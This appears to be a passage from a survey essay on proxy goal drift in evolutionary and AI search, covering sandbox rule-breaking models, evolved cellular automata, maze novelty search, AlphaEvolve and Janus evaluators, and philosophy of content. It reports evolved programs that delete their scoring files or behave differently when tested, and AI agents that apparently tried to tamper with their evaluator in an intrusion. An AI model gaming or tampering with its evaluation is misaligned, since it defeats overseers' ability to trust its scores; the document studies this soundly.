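The task-only lineage lasts an average of 1.6 generations. The fixed linear policy survives, but a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any rule. With the best possible weights, and with a rule whose importance is 2.5 on a scale that ends at 3, most copies break the rule once the task's value exceeds 3.4. The learned policy does not respond to the task's value. If the environment has rewarded the task *k* times in *n* encounters with a situation, the share taking the task action is

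$$f=\frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

Its weakness is that it also learns from the sandbox. Suppose a lineage has met a situation 100 times among humans, who never rewarded the task, and then enters the sandbox. After 100 encounters there, half of its copies break the rule. In general, reversing the majority's behaviour takes as many sandbox encounters as there were encounters among humans.

The first violation comes much sooner. After *N* encounters among humans, the chance that a randomly chosen copy breaks the rule at the *n*th sandbox encounter is about *n*/*N*, as long as *n* is much smaller than *N*. These chances add up to about *n*²/(2*N*), so at least one violation becomes more likely than not after about √(1.39*N*) encounters. For 10, 100 and 1,000 human encounters, Brennan and colleagues give medians of 4, 12 and 37 sandbox encounters. If an evaluator checks 100 copies at every encounter, the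 median for 1,000 human encounters falls to about 4. An evaluator who checks only what most copies do would miss this drift for hundreds of encounters.

The learned policy can arise without any learning by individuals. Brennan and colleagues prove that selection among many lineages, each with its own fixed *f*, changes the population's average in exactly the same way if the starting mix is right. The proof assumes that rare lineages never disappear. In a finite population, most lineages with a strong tendency toward the task would die out during the human phase, so a reversal would require mutation to bring them back.

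How long good conduct lasts depends on the learner's memory. A learner that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result gradually forgets old ones, and its behaviour reverses within seven encounters in the sandbox, however long it spent among humans. An absolute prohibition cannot be reversed, but it is dangerous if the designer is wrong. If humans in fact reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, the lineage dies out after an average of 20 encounters.

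### Small neural networks in the same environments

Brennan and colleagues then tested whether small neural networks behave like the learned policy. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they earn reward. Networks of each kind trained either on only the newest observation or on examples replayed from their whole history. They trained for 20,000 generations in the human environment, encountering each situation about 139 times, and then spent 3,000 generations in the sandbox.

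The prediction network with full replay came close to human reward frequencies, with a regret of 0.001. After 21 sandbox encounters per situation, it broke rules with a probability of 0.12, compared with 0.13 for the learned policy. Without replay, prediction networks broke rules more than 97 per cent of the time after 3.5 encounters. Replay also preserved rule-breaking learned in the sandbox. When the sandbox came first, the network with full replay still broke rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations among humans, whereas the network without replay fell below that rate in about 30 generations.

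REINFORCE networks had much higher regret, above 1, because they came close to always taking the action that the environment rewards more often. Yet where humans never reward the task, they always followed the rule across the range of situations they had trained on, and with full replay they kept following it in the sandbox. Growth regret therefore ranks a network that reliably keeps the rules below one that breaks them 12 per cent of the time after sandbox training. A designer who cares mainly about absolute rules should measure violations directly.

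The REINFORCE networks did less well outside their training range. When the task was twice as valuable as any in training, their probability of breaking a rule was 0.69 with replay and 0.83 without it. For the prediction networks, the probabilities were 0.09 and 0.08.

Brennan and colleagues begin with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. They acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behaviour. Their model assumes that the environment always observes an agent's action correctly, so it excludes agents that tamper with their evaluator, as the OpenAI agents tried to do. They propose repeating the experiment on a language model, once with human training before sandbox training and once with the order reversed.

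### How the three models compare

The models differ in almost every part of the evolutionary process.

| | Braganza | Eicher | Brennan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Practice and effort | Sets of beliefs | Shares of copies taking each action |
| Copying | A winner passes on its practice with a small error | Offspring inherit all beliefs, in some runs with mutation | Copies inherit the policy, which experience can update |
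| Selection | Low proxy output risks removal | Lottery weighted by test score | Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce |
| Link between proxy and goal | Goal angle | Correlation, or the mix of clusters | Difference between sandbox and human rewards |

In all three, a high score can occur whether the goal is served well or badly. Eicher's fitness was nearly the same for a useless test and a perfect one. Braganza's winners included both talented agents and agents who simply worked for the proxy. In the sandbox of Brennan and colleagues, the fastest-growing lineage soon dies out among humans.

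Braganza and Eicher also both found that stronger selection often changes the speed of evolution more than its endpoint. This is less true when mutation keeps supplying better-scoring variants, as the jump in fitness in Eicher's results shows. Drift also requires variation. When Braganza started every agent with a fully goal-oriented practice and made copying exact, the practices never changed.

Drift ends at different points in these models, and the covariance in the Price equation explains why. In Braganza's model, motivated agents work harder when their practice serves the goal, which raises their proxy output. At some angle, this advantage balances the advantage of working for the proxy, and selection no longer favors a change in either direction. In the sandbox, following the rule never helps a copy reproduce, so selection favors breaking it until almost every copy does. Eicher's benign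 and deceptive beliefs earn the same average score, so selection favors neither, and chance largely determines which spread.

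## Evolved rules and programs on test tasks

In the simulations above, the link between proxy and goal is built into the model. When an evolved system has to perform a task, the link depends on how the task works and which cases the system is scored on, and the experimenter can easily misjudge it.

### Cellular automata that classify by majority

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at the same moment by the same rule. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours. A rule table lists the next value for every possible neighbourhood. With neighbourhoods of three cells, the table for "copy the local majority" is:

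| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) used a genetic algorithm to evolve such tables for a task from earlier work by Packard. The row has 149 cells joined in a circle. If it starts with more ones than zeros, every cell should become 1 and stay 1; otherwise, every cell should become 0. Each neighbourhood has seven cells, so a table has 128 entries and there are 2^128 possible rules.

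The task is trivial for a program that can count the ones, but each cell's next state depends on at most seven cells, so information must travel long distances along the row. Copying the local majority doesn't work, because where a block of ones meets a block of zeros, the cells on each side already match their local majority and the boundary never moves. The seven-cell version of this rule got none of 10,000 random starting patterns right.

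*A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* (Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield) reports 300 runs of the genetic algorithm, each with a population of 100 rules. In every generation, the program draws 100 new starting patterns and runs each rule on them for about 320 steps. A rule's fitness is the share of patterns for which all 149 cells end with the correct value. The program copies the best 20 rules unchanged and fills the other 80 places with their crossed and mutated offspring.

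The goal is a rule that classifies any starting pattern, but the score uses only one row length and mostly easy patterns, in which the share of ones is far from one half. The program spreads this share evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the patterns are within four percentage points of one half. If a coin toss determined each cell, about two-thirds would be that close. The researchers chose easy patterns because the genetic algorithm very rarely found a good rule when they scored rules on coin-toss patterns, as it could make little progress from its random starting rules.

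### Large blocks as a sign of the majority

In the first generations, the best rules turned every pattern into all ones, or every pattern into all zeros, and scored 0.5. Most runs then arrived at a block-expanding rule. In one typical case, the row becomes all zeros unless it contains a block of at least seven adjacent, or almost adjacent, ones, in which case the block grows until it fills the row. Other runs produced the opposite rule, which expands blocks of zeros.

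A large block of ones is a reasonable sign that ones are the majority when most patterns are lopsided. A row of 149 cells has about a 2 per cent chance of containing seven consecutive ones if 30 per cent of its cells are ones, and about a 97 per cent chance if 70 per cent are. Block-expanding rules therefore scored between 0.9 and 1.0.

Das and colleagues then tested the rules on 10,000 coin-toss patterns at each of three row lengths. The last row of the table gives the results for a rule that Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand for research on reliable computation.

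| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-expanding, from a typical run | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Evolved in a rarer run (first) | 69.7% | 58.0% | 52.2% |
| Evolved in a rarer run (second) | 74.2% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Evolved in a rarer run (third) | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Designed by hand | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Longer patterns are more likely to contain seven adjacent ones by chance, which explains the fall in the first row. A coin-toss pattern contains such a block about 44 per cent of the time at 149 cells, 90 per cent at 599 and 98 per cent at 999. A rule that answers "ones" exactly when the pattern contains such a block would therefore be right about 63, 55 and 51 per cent of the time, close to the measured figures. At 999 cells, almost every pattern has a block, so the rule nearly always answers "ones". Mitchell and colleagues saw this kind of bias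 in a rule that expands zeros, which went to all zeros almost every time in long patterns with slightly more ones than zeros.

A rule that ignores its input and always answers "zeros" is right half the time at any row length. From that starting point, evolution raised the score from 0.5 to more than 0.9. Accuracy on coin-toss patterns rose from 50 to 65 per cent with 149 cells, but only from 50 to 50.3 per cent with 999 cells. Because accuracy did not fall, these runs are not proxy goal drift. They show that the score can rise a lot while accuracy barely improves outside the conditions in which the rules evolved.

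### Which defects in the score mattered

The 1993 experiments originally gave each rule partial credit for the share of cells that had the right value at the last step, so a rule could score well without ever completing the task. When Mitchell and colleagues counted only complete answers, the average rule did much worse than its score suggested. They then repeated the experiment, giving credit only for complete answers. The same block-expanding strategies evolved, and the best rules again reached about 95 per cent on the easy patterns. Partial credit had therefore inflated the average score but had not caused the strategy.

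A fixed stopping time caused a worse problem. In some early tests, every rule ran for the same number of steps on a small, unchanging set of patterns. Some evolved rules flipped the whole row between all zeros and all ones at every step. They happened to show the correct answer when they were scored, but would have been wrong one step later, and they did very poorly on other starting patterns. Packard had handled the same problem by scoring several of the final steps. Mitchell and colleagues instead drew the number of steps at random, so that no rule could depend on it.

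The easy patterns caused a more lasting problem. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) explains that they helped the search at the start but later stopped pushing it toward better rules. If two rules differ only on the 8 per cent of patterns that are nearly balanced, and one is right 12 percentage points more often on those, its score will be about 1 point higher on average. But chance in drawing the 100 test patterns shifts the score of a rule near 95 per cent by about 2 points, so selection can barely favour the better rule.

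### The rules that did better

Seven of the 300 runs produced clearly better rules. Their scores were also between 0.9 and 1.0, so a designer could not have picked them out by fitness. The difference appeared only on coin-toss patterns and longer rows.

The best of these rules compares the sizes of neighbouring regions. Over short distances, areas with many ones fill with ones and areas with many zeros fill with zeros. Where a region of zeros on the left meets a region of ones on the right, a checkerboard of alternating cells appears between them and spreads in both directions. It reaches the far edge of the smaller region first and cuts that region off, so the larger one can expand. Das and colleagues call the moving boundaries particles because they carry information across the row. In the run that produced this rule, the best score stayed at 0.5 for seven generations, reached 0.61 in the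 eighth, and then rose in several more jumps.

All 300 runs used the same score and settings and differed only in their random numbers, so the score made the block-expanding outcome likely but not inevitable. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the rarity of better rules partly to early specialization. A good rule must treat ones and zeros alike, but a population gains fitness sooner by learning to expand only one of them. For about the first 30 generations of the 1993 runs, most rule tables contained similar numbers of ones and zeros, as they also did when the researchers turned selection off. Each population then shifted toward tables with more ones or more zeros, and extending 16 of the runs to 300 generations did not improve their best scores.

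*Towards the efficient evolution of particle-based computation in cellular automata* (2011) gets around this by adding a fast test, based on data compression, that detects promising patterns in how a row changes over time. Searches guided by this test almost always got past block-expanding rules. The test is also a proxy, but it favours the intermediate steps toward a good rule. Mitchell and colleagues had been exploring a different remedy, in which the starting patterns also evolve and so stay difficult as the rules improve.

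### Deceptive mazes and novelty search

Easy patterns hid the weakness of block-expanding rules. In the maze described at the beginning, by contrast, the weakness was visible in the scored trials, where robots scored by distance to the goal got stuck behind a wall.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a radical answer in 2008, which was to leave the goal out of the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending its run somewhere that earlier robots did not. They tried it on mazes in which a search that rewarded closeness to the goal could get stuck. Sipper and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own simulator. They calculate a robot's novelty as

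$$\mathrm{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,\mu_i)$$

where *d* is the distance between the robot's final position *x* and μᵢ, the *i*th nearest final position among the current population and an archive of up to 1,000 earlier robots. The number of neighbours, *k*, is 15.

If hundreds of robots have already stopped behind the wall, another one that stops there scores close to zero. A robot that moves away from the goal and reaches a corridor where no others have stopped scores well, and its offspring can continue from there. The search can therefore build on controllers that selection by distance to the goal would discard.

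Sipper and colleagues tested two mazes with 500 runs per method and counted a run as successful if a robot came within two cells of the goal. Each evolutionary run had a population of 200 controllers and lasted up to 500 generations. Random search drew 100,000 controllers, the maximum for an evolutionary run, and kept the best.

| Method | First maze | Second, harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
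| Random search | 9 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Novelty search | 322 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| SAFE | 328 of 500 | 17 of 500 |
| Distance and novelty, fixed equal weights | 307 of 500 | 17 of 500 |

In the first maze, selecting for distance did worse than drawing controllers at random. If the two methods were equally good, random search would get all nine successes only about once in 500 such experiments. The proxy therefore hindered the search, keeping the population in an area from which mutation could not easily escape.

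Novelty is also a proxy, and it does not depend on reaching the goal. It worked in the first maze because a robot that keeps reaching new places must eventually come near the exit. In the second maze, it succeeded in only 2 per cent of runs. Sipper and colleagues also point out that novelty does not reward a robot for staying at the goal once others have been there. The experiment avoids this problem by stopping as soon as one robot arrives.

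### SAFE and the evolution of the objective function

Sipper and colleagues designed SAFE, short for Solution and Fitness Evolution, to find a suitable score automatically. It keeps a population of 200 robot controllers and another of 200 objective functions. Each objective function is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, *a* and *b*, and gives a controller the score

$$O(S)=a\cdot\frac{1}{\text{distance to goal}}+b\cdot\text{novelty}$$

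Every objective function scores every controller, and the controller's fitness is the highest score it receives.

The objective functions also need a fitness measure, so the original problem recurs one level up. Sipper and colleagues first rewarded objective functions whose scores correlated with the controllers' actual distance to the goal. This led back to the dead end behind the wall, because distance to the goal was the misleading measure that the objective functions were meant to replace. In the version that worked, an objective function is fitter the more its values of *a* and *b* differ from those of other objective functions, and the robots' performance has no effect on its fitness.

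SAFE solved about as many mazes as novelty search. The small differences in the table, including the 17 successes against 10 in the harder maze, could be due to chance. In successful runs, the objective functions had an average *a* of about 0.84 and an average *b* of about 0.99, which Sipper and colleagues interpret as a fairly even balance between seeking the goal and seeking novelty.

The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. Neither term can be negative, so the highest score always comes from an objective function with large values of *a* and *b*. The first term is at most 0.5 until a robot comes within two cells of the goal and ends the run, whereas novelty is an average distance in cells and can be much larger. The winning objective function therefore needs a *b* close to 1, while its *a* matters less. This would produce the reported averages even if the evolved values reflected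 nothing about mazes.

The last row of the table supports this interpretation. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with both weights fixed at 0.5 did about as well as SAFE, so most of the improvement came from adding novelty to the score. Because the researchers had chosen novelty in advance, the results do not yet show that a program can discover a good objective without being given its main component.

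### Cases from digital evolution

When an evolved system fails, researchers often correct the scoring and continue without studying the failure in a controlled experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects first-hand accounts of these failures. Three of them involve different mechanisms.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would walk or crawl. The score did not specify how they should move, and tall, rigid creatures evolved that moved fast by falling over. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims removed the advantage of falling by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

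In the second case, a program damaged the measuring process. In an experiment on automatic program repair, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, which they had stored in files. Many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code treated the missing files as a perfect match for that program and others in the population. Like H59 in Eurisko, the program changed the record that determined its value, but unlike H59 it also raised its competitors' scores.

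The third mechanism is that programs behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speed stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random, but programs then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main environment.

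Ofria's programs show that evolution can produce behaviour that goes wrong only in unscored situations, despite the earlier objection that such behaviour is too specific to arise by random change. Selection favoured every step toward it, because a program that passed the test and then copied itself quickly left more offspring.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* cannot establish how often any of this happens. Its organizers selected the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits". They had asked for surprising stories through mailing lists, so nobody had a reason to submit an experiment that went as planned. The number of such experiments is unknown, and it is usually unclear from an anecdote whether the same thing happened in one run or every run. The cellular automata and the mazes provide much better evidence about frequency because the researchers counted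 all their runs, but only for those tasks.

The anecdotes are stronger evidence that a mechanism is possible, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that selection can produce behaviour that depends on the test. A designer can then check for that behaviour.

### Program search with language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the evolutionary loop to computer programs, using a language model instead of random mutation. The model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs and scores each new program. The argument about unscored abilities rests partly on the premise that copying errors do harm more often than they repair it. That premise is less certain here because the model's changes draw on the parent code and the user's advice.

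Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and found better ones in several. In the mode they used most, each program is a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. The program's score is the quality of the best object it finds.

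This score is an excellent proxy if the user wants the object, but a poor one for finding a search method to use elsewhere. A program that makes tiny improvements to a nearly perfect object can score well late in a run and be useless from a random start. Georgiev and colleagues accept that the search programs may be hard to interpret, since the final object can still be studied. When they want a general method, they instead score each program on problems of many sizes.

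Objects of this kind are also unusually easy to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, report that confirming a procedure AlphaEvolve found for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices takes less than a millisecond, and checking an arrangement of 593 points in 11 dimensions takes about 0.6 seconds. When a program can verify every condition exactly, selection is very unlikely to favor candidates that score well but miss the goal.

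Many evaluators are incomplete. Suppose a problem asks for a function that never falls below zero, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A search that produces thousands of candidates may find a function that dips below zero between two of those points and scores highly because of the dip. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical and say it strongly affects the quality of the results.

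*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a separate project that had to deal with similar false successes. The project used AlphaEvolve to search for ranking functions, which help prove that a procedure in algebraic geometry makes progress. The scoring code stayed fixed while the candidate programs changed. The mathematicians could detect when an apparently perfect score resulted from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring system. They conclude that the correctness of an evolved program cannot be separated from the specification of its score, which includes the test cases, penalties, tie-breaking rules and the search's stopping point.

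Scores can also overstate progress even when they have no obvious defect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The programs grew from a fairly simple design into one with complicated gating and regularization, but on test data they improved on the initial program by less than expected. This can happen when a search fits the particular data used to compute its score. The researchers still recommend these methods for safety problems that can be reduced to optimizing one or a few numbers, but warn that building a good scoring environment takes a lot of work.

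These projects show that users need to check high scores, but none reports how often a search exploited its evaluator, so readers can't estimate from them how many high scores are false.

### Janus and its protein example

Checking a candidate can also be too slow to do every time. Liu and colleagues report that a realistic test of one battery-charging method takes about four days and a large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours. A search that generates thousands of candidates needs a faster substitute test for most of them.

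Researchers illustrated the danger of proxy drift with green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists have measured in many variants. They trained a proxy to predict fluorescence using variants close to the natural sequence, then froze it and used it to guide a search over a wider range of sequences. As the search moved away from the training examples, the proxy score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

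This example fits the definition of proxy goal drift better than the cellular automata or the mazes do, because selecting sequences by the proxy made them worse by the intended standard. The mechanism is extremal Goodhart, since the proxy was reliable only near the sequences on which Liu and colleagues had trained it. However, this is a single example with one protein, so it does not show how common such declines are.

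Their program, Janus, changes the evaluators as the search proceeds. A language model writes the candidate programs and also writes small programs that predict how well a candidate will do. The system fits these evaluators to an archive of real test results. It then works in a cycle:

1. The language model writes new candidates, starting from programs that have passed a real test.
2. Several evaluators predict each candidate's quality, and the candidate waits in a pool.
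3. At intervals, the system chooses a candidate for the expensive real test, favouring those that look good, those about which the evaluators are uncertain and those unlike earlier programs.
4. If the real test finds the candidate valid, it may join the population.
5. The result goes into the archive, and the system uses it to refit, replace or reweight the evaluators.

The weight of an evaluator depends on its record with similar candidates. Its credit is

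$$F=(1-\alpha)F_{\text{archive}}+\alpha g,\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

where *F*_archive measures how well it ranks the programs in the archive, *g* measures how often and how much its recommendations have improved on the best program so far, *n* is the number of its recommendations that have had a real test, and κ is a constant. With κ = 5, the two parts count equally after five tests. An evaluator that recommends attractive failures soon loses influence over candidates of that kind.

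On five design tasks with three runs each, Liu and colleagues compared Janus with an ordinary search that gave every candidate the real test. The table gives the number of real tests each method needed to reach 99 per cent of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Optical device that separates wavelengths | 48 | 40 |
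| Control of a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivery of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

On average, Janus needed 59 per cent fewer real tests than the ordinary search, and its final results were better on all five tasks. But the ordinary search never used a proxy for those tests to select candidates, so it was not at risk of the failure in the protein example. The comparison shows that Janus saves effort, but it doesn't show how much changing the evaluators protects against drift.

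A closer test is the version of Janus in which the evaluators did not evolve. Its final improvement was 5.2 per cent on the network task, compared with 6.0 per cent for the full system, and 430 per cent on the optical task, compared with 656 per cent. These are rough estimates from only three runs, and the full system's results on the optical task varied widely. In three tasks, evolved evaluators also ranked later candidates better than the initial evaluators did, based on 40 candidates not used to fit them.

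Choosing evaluators by their overall rank correlation with the real results worked less well than choosing those that identified the best programs. On the optical task, choosing by correlation reduced the final improvement to 405 per cent. The outcome depends on how a proxy ranks the few candidates that selection will copy, as in the example where rules that gamed the proxy took over despite a positive correlation.

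The strongest protection in Janus is probably the rule that a candidate must pass a real test before it can become a parent. A mistaken evaluator can still waste tests, but the search cannot build on the evaluator's mistakes for generation after generation, which is what happened in the protein search. The rule does not protect against errors in the real test. In the battery task, that test is a computer simulation of a cell, so a charging method that exploited an error in the simulation would pass.

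## What the test setups leave out about meaning

In its battery task, Janus checked charging methods against a computer simulation of a cell instead of a real battery. It treated the simulation as the truth, although somebody wrote the equations behind it. Many other test setups also rely on a substitute for the truth, so they may not measure what the designer meant. Even with a perfect measure, it can be unclear what goal an evolved system is pursuing, and researchers can hide this uncertainty by naming part of a program "goal" or "belief".

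### A formula in place of the intended goal

The substitution problem is that a test setup compares one formula with another. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test setup measures how far selection on a proxy moves behaviour away from a reference objective.
2. The reference objective is a formula that the experimenter wrote down.
3. What the designer wants may not match any formula that the designer can write.
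4. The test therefore shows divergence between two formulas, and is evidence about the intended goal only if the reference objective is close to that goal.

The reference objective for the cleaning robot was its battery charge at the end of a trial. The designer presumably wants a full battery only because the robot needs one to clean. A robot that never leaves the charger gets a perfect reference score and cleans nothing. If selection came to favour such robots, the experimenter would record no drift. Conversely, robots that learn to charge to 70 per cent, enough for a full round of cleaning, would appear to have drifted even though they clean the floors as well as before.

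The best defense of these test setups is that nobody could measure drift without a known reference. Two people who disagree about whether a population has moved away from what its designer meant need a quantity they can both check. Researchers can also learn about selection even if the reference is nobody's goal. The Price equation does not depend on what a quantity means, so a test setup can show when selection on one quantity lowers another.

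This reply works for claims about how drift works. It does not show that the second quantity represents what a designer wants in a real system, and showing that requires separate evidence. In some tasks that evidence is easy to get. The researchers who evolved cellular automata wanted a rule that finds the majority, and "more ones than zeros" expresses that completely. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a similar example, proving a precisely stated theorem. If a sound proof checker decides success, the criterion and the desired outcome are the same.

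Eicher's simulation separates an evaluator's view of what is worthy from what is actually good for the world, which is the right distinction for this problem. But it represents both with random numbers, so it provides no evidence about how close any real test is to what is good.

### What the frog detects

The indeterminacy problem remains even if the reference objective is perfect. If the lamp stood in front of the charger in every room used for selection, a learner that seeks lamps could have earned the same scores as one that seeks chargers. Nobody could then tell from the scores which had evolved.

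Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades using the example of a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The signal in the frog's visual system that triggers this movement might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", and what counts as a mistake depends on which meaning is right. If someone flicks a small, dark, inedible pellet past the frog and it snaps, the frog has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

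The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys attempts to settle such questions by asking what natural selection favoured the signal for. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that selection cannot distinguish features that always occur together. If flies and small, dark, moving things coincide in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. People can describe the frog's detector either way, but then its meaning depends on their choice of description rather than on a fact about the frog.

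The standard reply is that selection favours a trait *for* an effect only if that effect helped the trait spread. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The two always occur together, but only pumping helped the animal's ancestors, so selection favoured hearts for pumping.

This answers Fodor's objection where one of the two features made no difference, but it does not settle the frog's case, where both mattered. Detecting small, dark, moving things let ancestral frogs catch them, and the food in them kept the frogs alive. Karen Neander illustrates the difficulty with an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the animals reach higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Every step contributed to the gene's spread, so "what selection favoured it for" could refer to any of them.

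Ruth Millikan and Neander resolve the question in different ways. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, in this case the one that catches prey. In her view, the signal represents whatever had to be true for that system to benefit the frog. Snapping fed a frog only when food was there, so the signal means "frog food". Critics object that the benefit also depended on the fly carrying no disease and no crow standing nearby, so the theory may imply that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about".

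Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that the system has. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, not to nutrition, so the signal represents those features. A frog can still make mistakes on this view. For example, a frog with certain brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, are a harder case for Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the brain state means "fewer snorf this way", although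 a kimu may never have seen a snorf, while on Neander's it means "red". Millikan accepts her theory's result, and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food when nutrition is invisible.

Others doubt that such cases have a single answer. Papineau thinks the content is indeterminate in creatures whose minds do not separate beliefs from desires, and Dennett accepts this indeterminacy. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem since Fodor raised it, and says some of the most important objections to such theories still lack a satisfactory answer.

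### Lamp or charger

The cleaning robot's rule "if the lamp is ahead, drive forward" raises the same question. Unlike the biologist, the experimenter can read the code that copies rules and see which quantity caused the copying. The table applies the two theories to the rule under two scores.

| What the program scores | Meaning on Millikan's theory | Meaning on Neander's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals on the lit tile | Lit tile this way | Light ahead |
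| Battery charge | Charger this way | Light ahead |

When the program scores arrivals, neither theory implies that the rule means "charger", because charging the battery never helped the rule get copied, however often the two occurred together. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker here than in the frog case, at least as a reason to doubt whether selection acted on the proxy or on the intended goal. When the program scores battery charge, the same dispute arises as for the frog, because the rule responds to light but is copied for reaching the charger.

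These theories define a trait's function by its history of selection, whereas people often define a tool's function by what its maker intended. A robot in an evolutionary program has both kinds of function. The robot that steps on and off the lit tile does what it was selected to do but not what its maker intended, which is one way to describe proxy goal drift.

History-based theories also have the odd consequence that two identical rules can differ in meaning. Philosophers test such theories with Swampman, an exact physical copy of a living person that forms by accident. He has no history of selection, so on these theories his brain states have no meaning. A classifier system can easily produce a similar case by randomly generating a rule identical to one that took 500 generations to evolve. The two rules differ in history, and perhaps in meaning, but they fire on the same inputs and take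 the same action, so a designer who wants to predict the robot's behaviour can ignore the difference.

### What a separation test can settle

A separation test shows which cue controls behaviour, and for a small rule set it can do so completely. The robot's three sensor bits allow only eight inputs. Suppose that in the rooms used for selection, the charger was within reach only when the lamp was visible. Two of the eight inputs then never occurred. With two possible actions for each input, four complete behaviours are consistent with the record, and two trials, one for each missing input, are enough to identify the robot's.

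This works because the experimenter can list every input. A robot with 20 sensor bits has more than a million possible inputs, and if half never occurred during selection, testing those the same way would take 524,288 trials. The list also covers only sensor readings, not their causes. A lamp, a patch of sunlight and a reflection may all set the first bit to 1, and a rule that reads only that bit cannot distinguish between them. The experimenter can test the robot with each, but nobody can list everything else that might set the bit to 1.

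No separation test can decide between Millikan and Neander, because both expect the frog to snap at the pellet and disagree only about whether it has made a mistake. Pietroski suggests planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, which the kimu would then join. Millikan could accept this prediction and say that the kimu had misread where the snorf were. Fred Dretske met the same difficulty with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. Tiny internal magnets guide them down to oxygen-free sediment, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. Dretske had hoped to find a clear natural example of misrepresentation, but he concluded that this was not one, because the magnets may represent only the direction of the local magnetic field, which they indicated correctly.

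The key-and-chest test has the same limit, since the agents' detours show that keys guided their route but not what the keys meant to them.

Researchers can measure drift without settling what goal a system has learned, because they can judge failure against what the designer intended. The question does matter when they claim that a system has learned a particular goal. On Papineau's view, a single condition-action rule may have no determinate goal, because nothing in it separates information about the world from a preference about it. Agents with both an action network and an evaluation network, like those of Ackley and Littman, are better candidates for having one.

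### Names that prove nothing

The labelling problem is that a programmer can make a program appear to have a goal by typing the word "goal". Drew McDermott made this complaint in a short, funny article, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Ireson-Paine writes, in a commentary with the same title, that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

*wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the central passage from McDermott, who wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

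Melanie Mitchell, who also worked on the cellular automata, revived McDermott's warning about "wishful mnemonics" 45 years later. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes their lure as one of the fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) illustrates her point with a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then find it natural to believe that it does something much like human reading.

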